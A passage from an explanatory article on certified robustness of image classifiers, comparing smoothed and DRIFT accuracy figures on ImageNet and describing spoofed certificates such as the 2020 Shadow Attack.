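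On ImageNet, Guesmi and Shafique compare certified accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy, with accuracy under attack, an upper bound. A smoothed ResNet-50 has a certified accuracy of 56% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and 20% at a limit of 3, while DRIFT's accuracy under attack is 65.13% and 27.45% respectively. They warn that the two kinds of figure are not equivalent, yet write that DRIFT "exceeds" the smoothed network. The figures don't establish this, because the smoothed network may be more robust than its certificate guarantees, and DRIFT less robust than the attacks showed. Even the limit of 3 is small, since it allows a change of only about 2/255 per colour value when spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image.

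*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly criticises smoothing in general because its guarantees usually don't cover all the changes that people would fail to notice, and because it takes a lot of computation. Smoothing's guarantees are also statistical, because the defence estimates $p$ from a finite number of draws. Verifiers can contain mistakes too. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

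### Spoofed certificates

A certificate covers only the set of perturbations in its definition, not every change that preserves the picture's meaning. A certificate for rotation, for example, covers the rotations a particular program produces, with that program's interpolation and the black corners it leaves. Tilting a real camera also changes the perspective and brings new background into view, and the proof doesn't cover those changes.

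An attacker can also obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. In 2020 Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein presented the Shadow Attack, which changes a picture by far more than the certified norm ball allows. It keeps the changes smooth and similar across the colour channels, so they look like a faint shadow or tint. The attack moves the picture deep into the region of a wrong class, so the defence gives the wrong label and certifies that no small change would alter it.

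This leaves the certificates mathematically valid, although *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes it as breaking certifiable defences. In the two-input classifier, changing both values of $(0.5,\ 0.8)$ by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score of 0.2 by at most $3\varepsilon$, so the correct answer has a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.067. If an attacker moves the input to $(0.2,\ 0.9)$, the score becomes −0.5 and the answer "negative" has a certified radius of 0.167. If people would still call the altered input positive, the wrong answer now has a larger certified radius than the correct one had. A certificate for rotations can be exploited in the same way, because an attacker can recolour a picture until the network misclassifies it at every angle.
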